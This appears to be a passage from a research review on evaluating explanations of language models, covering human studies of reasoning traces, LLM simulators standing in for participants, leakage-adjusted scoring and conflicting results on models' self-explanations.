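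Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual decision process, and distinguishes this from being plausible or useful. If people predict the model's answers better after reading an explanation, that shows the explanation is useful but is only weak evidence that it is faithful.

### Reading the reasoning itself

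Before answering, many recent models write a long text called a reasoning trace, which users may read as a record of how the model worked. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one.

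Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a sentence, what it would change to, and four earlier sentences, and chose the earlier sentence whose removal would cause the change. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them agreed on a sentence, they were right only about 40% of the time. Their educational background and experience with AI made no difference.

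In one problem, about James, who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint is an obvious choice, but deleting it does not have the effect the question asks about.

The deletion test can miss dependencies that a reader would reasonably see. The length of the sprint also appears in the original problem, so the model can still find it there after the earlier sentence is deleted. A reader who picks that sentence may be right about where in the trace the information came from and wrong only about the effect of deleting it. The study gives good evidence that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but it didn't test whether they can predict the model's answer to a new problem, which they might do better.

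A model can also answer correctly when its trace is nonsense. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on traces swapped between unrelated maths problems. They solved 82% of new problems similar to those in their training without writing any valid traces. A reader could learn little from such a trace about how the model would answer the next problem. The researchers did not test whether traces record the computation behind an answer, and they note that the model may still have done useful reasoning internally.

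Other studies with human readers have asked for opinions or observed how people search for errors. In Pal, Bau and Singh's *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), 15 researchers in computing or healthcare rated traces for medical calculations. Pal and colleagues asked for ratings partly because many participants lacked the medical expertise to use the traces for a task. The participants preferred traces that led different models to the same answer, but the study compared only four ways of producing traces, and a trace can lead several models to the same wrong answer.

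In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people looking for errors in traces focused on the initial plan, others focused on the key assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Long traces overwhelmed them, and they had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some checked individual steps with a web search or against what they already knew.

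## Language models in place of human participants

Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers made at most 1,400 predictions in total. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to make the predictions instead. Three of those models each made about 122,000 predictions without explanations and about 122,000 with explanations. At that scale, the researchers could compare 18 models on seven sets of questions, which would cost far too much with paid participants.

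An LLM simulator is a language model that takes the participant's place. Its accuracy is evidence about people only if the explanations that help it most also help people most. That may not hold, because a simulator might have enough knowledge of the subject not to need the explanation, or it might use a pattern in the explanation that no person would notice. Even if simulators and people rank explanations in the same order, the simulator's score doesn't measure how accurate people would be.

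### Separating content from leaked answers

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of this kind, used a small language model called T5 as the simulator. The models being explained answered common-sense questions or judged how two sentences were related, and wrote a sentence or so of explanation. The researchers trained T5 to predict these models' answers, sometimes hiding the question or the explanation during training so that T5 could predict from either or both.

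If T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone, the researchers counted the explanation as leaking. They measured how much explanations improved T5's accuracy over seeing only the question, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two results:

LAS = ½ (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations).

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The ordinary average gain is 26 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2 = 10. A method can therefore produce high accuracy but a low adjusted score. With one method's explanations, T5 predicted 93.7% of the answers on the sentence task, but the adjusted score was −15.8 because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead T5. The score can also depend heavily on a few items. About 97% of the explanations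 that people wrote for that task leaked, so the remaining 3% made up half of the score.

To check T5 against people, three of the researchers played the simulator on 600 items. Their results matched T5's fairly well on which explanations leaked (a correlation of 0.53) but less well on which ones helped (0.29). On 159 items, T5 was wrong without the explanation and right with it. The researchers showed the same change on only 50 of those items, often because they could already predict the answer from the question.

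Hase and colleagues also collected 902 quality ratings from crowd workers. The ratings did not track the adjusted score. They were most strongly associated with leakage, so the workers tended to prefer explanations that gave the answer away.

### Screening explanations before a user study

Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), proposed using simulators to inform user studies rather than replace them. Their method, SimEvals, trains a predictor on the material that participants in a planned study would see. If the predictor does no better with an explanation than without it, the researcher can drop that explanation before recruiting anyone.

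The researchers compared predictors with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, with human results from Hase and Bansal. In the second, people judged whether increasing one feature would raise the model's output. In the third, they judged whether a model's training data was faulty, with the average age replacing the real age of some high earners. For the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 crowd workers per condition. SHAP, like LIME, scores the importance of each feature. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

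| Task | Material shown | Predictor correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of increasing a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Faulty training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
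| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The explanations that worked best for the predictor also worked best for people, including on the last two tasks, where different explanations worked best. The forward-simulation result adds little to this, because much of the predictor's accuracy with LIME may come from leakage. Unlike Hase and Bansal's students, the predictor saw an explanation of the item it had to predict.

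People were far less accurate than the predictor even with the best explanations. SHAP may also have misled them, though the evidence for this is weak. Their accuracy with SHAP had a 95% interval of about 35% to 48%, below the 50% expected from guessing if yes and no were equally common, but it did not differ significantly from the accuracy of people without explanations. It is easy to misread a positive SHAP score as meaning that increasing the feature will raise the output. A predictor trained with feedback would not reveal this misunderstanding, because it can learn to ignore a score that doesn't help.

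Mills, Su and colleagues built ALMANACS (2023), a benchmark in which one language model predicts another's answers with the help of explanations. On average across the benchmark's topics, none of the four kinds of explanation they tested did better than no explanation. This null result doesn't show whether the explanations contained little useful information or the predicting model failed to use it.

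### Simulators that do the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examines that second possibility by studying ConSim, a protocol that Poché and others introduced in 2025. The simulator reads a description of a classification task, such as working out someone's profession from a short biography. It may also be given 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, which never come with explanations.

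As in the film-review study, the researchers balance the texts so that the classifier is right on half of them. Let a be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and b the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Then

score = (a + b) / 2.

The score is the average of two rates: the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and the share of its errors that the simulator matches. A simulator that always gives the true label matches all of the correct outputs and none of the errors, so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the errors, even if it matches every correct output. If it matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it has to match half of the errors.

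On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour. They must therefore have independently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. A biography that mentions both surgery and general practice, for example, could lead both models to the same wrong class. Some of the shared "errors" may also be correct classifications of texts that were mislabelled in the dataset.

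Balancing therefore stops a simulator from scoring well by knowing the true labels, but a simulator can still score well if it tends to make mistakes on the same texts as the classifier. On IMDB film reviews, simulators that saw only the class names gave the true label more than 90% of the time and matched the classifier on about half of the balanced texts.

Explanations made little difference to three of the four simulators, which averaged between 0.64 and 0.68 whatever they were shown. Concept-based explanations, which describe the classifier's internal patterns with lists of typical words, generally added one to three points. Word highlights significantly helped only one of the three, and written rationales helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation, so a researcher who used only that model might have concluded that explanations do harm.

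The quality of the explanation hardly seemed to matter either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Simulators averaged 0.712 with both methods.

Poché and colleagues' shortcut hypothesis is that simulators mostly classify the text themselves and that explanations change their answers only slightly. Explicitly telling simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even where they would have chosen a different label, generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most clearly on texts with easily confused labels, such as "anger" and "annoyance", where the simulator's own classification was less reliable.

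The researchers acknowledge that the evidence does not prove that simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations may have contained little that would help anyone. A useful further test would be to give simulators deliberately false explanations. If an explanation said that "teeth" counted against being a dentist and scores stayed the same, the simulator could hardly be relying on the explanation.

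### Hidden names and a second shortcut

To block this shortcut, one variant of ConSim replaces the class names with codes such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A simulator may still recognise a surgeon's biography, but without examples or explanations it has no information about which code means "surgeon", so it can only guess.

Now the explanation can help by revealing what the codes mean. To show this, the researchers added a baseline that only names the class, for example by linking Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". The baseline gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but a simulator that knows the code can go back to classifying the texts itself.

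With the class names hidden, the baseline scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real explanation method. With the names visible, it scored only 0.2 points higher than no explanation, so almost all of its benefit came from helping to work out the hidden names.

The best real method's lead of more than 11 points over no explanation is therefore hard to interpret. A concept described as "teeth" and "Dentistry" may provide information about the classifier, but it also reveals which code stands for dentists. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fix this, because synonyms and related words would still reveal them.

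Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Test simulators on more of the classifier's errors.
- Include a baseline that only leaks the class names.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of effects as well as their significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that simulators can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

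The first recommendation could create another shortcut on tasks with two classes. If the classifier is wrong on 80% of the test texts, a simulator that always gives the opposite of the true label scores 80%. The simulator could learn this strategy from the examples. A leakage baseline wouldn't reveal the problem, but a baseline with examples and no explanations would.

These experiments used simulators with no more than 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models may use explanations better, but they will probably also be better at classifying the texts without them.

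### Two answers about self-explanations

Even with stronger simulators, studies disagree about whether language models' explanations of their own answers help simulators predict the models' behaviour. Mayne and colleagues report that the explanations help, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such benefit in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026).

Most of the questions in the first study were about short records. A model might read a patient's age, blood pressure and other facts, and say whether the patient has heart disease. The simulator then predicted the model's answer for another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two facts. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

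normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 of the 27.5 points possible, or a normalised gain of 35%. All 18 models' explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

Part of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict too often that a change in the record would change the model's answer. When the model had kept its answer, the five simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. The two strongest simulators were less prone to this mistake and gained about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. The average gain therefore depends on how many weak simulators the researchers include.

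Most of the benefit also remained when the explanation came from another company's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. A model's own explanations gave a larger gain in all five model families, though the difference was generally smaller than for GPT-5. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own behaviour.

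Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. Some of these explanations may not have caused the errors, since all five simulators might have been wrong without them.

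Karvonen and colleagues started from real conversations. One AI model looked for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one response in 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to the wrong range.

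The simulator read the original conversation and judged whether a given edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. It then did the same with the model's explanation of its own behaviour. The two studies compare as follows:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to explain | A yes-or-no answer, usually about a short record | Something unexpected in a conversation |
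| What changes | Usually one or two facts | One feature of the prompt |
| Seen without the explanation | The question, the answer and the new question | The conversation and the proposed edit |
| Strongest simulators | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Effect of ordinary self-explanations | Gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points | No gain |

The difference doesn't seem to come from the models that wrote the explanations. Both studies tested explanations written by Qwen3-8B, which produced a normalised gain of 29% in the first study and no benefit in the second, although the model ran without step-by-step reasoning in the second. Simulator strength can't fully explain the difference either, because ordinary explanations didn't help even the weaker simulators in the second study.

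Both baselines include the model's original behaviour, so that isn't the difference either. When Mayne and colleagues hid the original answer, the largest gain came from the explanations of the smallest model, which had been the least useful under the standard baseline. That model nearly always chose the same class, so seeing a single answer was already very informative.

The difference in tasks is the most likely reason, and Karvonen and colleagues also point to it. A record contains a few named facts, so an explanation that says which ones mattered is likely to cover whichever fact is changed next. In a long conversation, almost any word could be the cause. The second study also selected surprising behaviour, for which a model's account of itself is probably least reliable. The edits that had no effect were ones an investigator had thought plausible enough to test, so a merely plausible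 explanation would not help a simulator rule them out.

They then used the results of the prompt experiments to train models to write better explanations. The training examples were reports that listed causes, edits and the measured effect of each edit. The trained models write such reports about new conversations without running experiments. These reports helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. The strong simulators did well from the conversation alone, but when given a report they followed specific claims that were often wrong. People might react like either group, and only a test with people could show which.

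Training models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour was simpler and worked better. These models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so this experiment gave no evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested three interpretability tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them helped a simulator predict the effects of edits. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

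### Highlighted evidence or written reasoning

The form of an explanation can matter as much as its source. Hong and Roth (June 2026) compared models' written explanations with feature attributions, which show the parts of the input that most affected an answer. Three models answered questions about a passage. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point change in exactly correct predictions.

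| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Sentence and words together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent English | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

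Reasoning written before the answer helped most. The plain sentence "The model mainly relies on…" followed by a quotation from the passage helped more than the models' own justifications. Rewriting for fluency removed most of the benefit. People might well prefer the fluent version, so their ratings could rank these explanations differently.

Much of the benefit of reasoning comes from information about the passage rather than the model, as the tests with swapped explanations suggested. In one case, the follow-up question was when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the simulator first predicted that the model would give a date. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage did not mention this office, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

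Hong and Roth found the same broad pattern with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator. They also trained small models to imitate the original ones, with or without explanations, and compared the results with GPT-5 mini's. The two methods agreed well for reasoning written before the answer, but for several attributions they agreed poorly or gave opposite results. A ranking can therefore depend on whether the simulator reads one explanation or learns from many.

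### What automated tests can screen for

Automated tests are most useful for rejecting explanations. If a predictor trained on a thousand examples does no better with an explanation than without it, a person who sees 15 examples is unlikely to benefit. A null result from a ready-made language model is weaker evidence, because it may have solved the task without using the explanation. Simulators can also detect explanations that leak answers, explanations that contradict the explained model's later behaviour, and test questions that are too easy to show any benefit.

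A simulator's success is a reason to run a user study, but it does not predict the study's result. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, explanations helped simulators far more than they helped people, and simulators and people gave the same answer only about 60% of the time.

A simulator also cannot measure how long people need to use an explanation. Mayne and colleagues compared models' explanations, which averaged 135 words, with reasoning traces averaging 722. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half a minute to read an explanation and three minutes to read a trace. A simulator's running time doesn't reflect that difference, or the extra seconds people needed in the alien experiments to look up a word like "windy".

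Vocabulary is a similar problem. A language model trained on medical texts already knows what HDL cholesterol is, so adding a glossary would hardly change its score, even if patients couldn't follow the explanation without one. A researcher could tell the simulator to answer like a patient who doesn't know the term, but would have to test patients to find out whether it was imitating them correctly.

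Researchers also need human participants to measure misplaced confidence. They can check whether the probabilities a simulator attaches to its predictions are too high, but that measures the simulator's own calibration. Hong and Roth had to ask their volunteers to learn how much explanations had raised their confidence.
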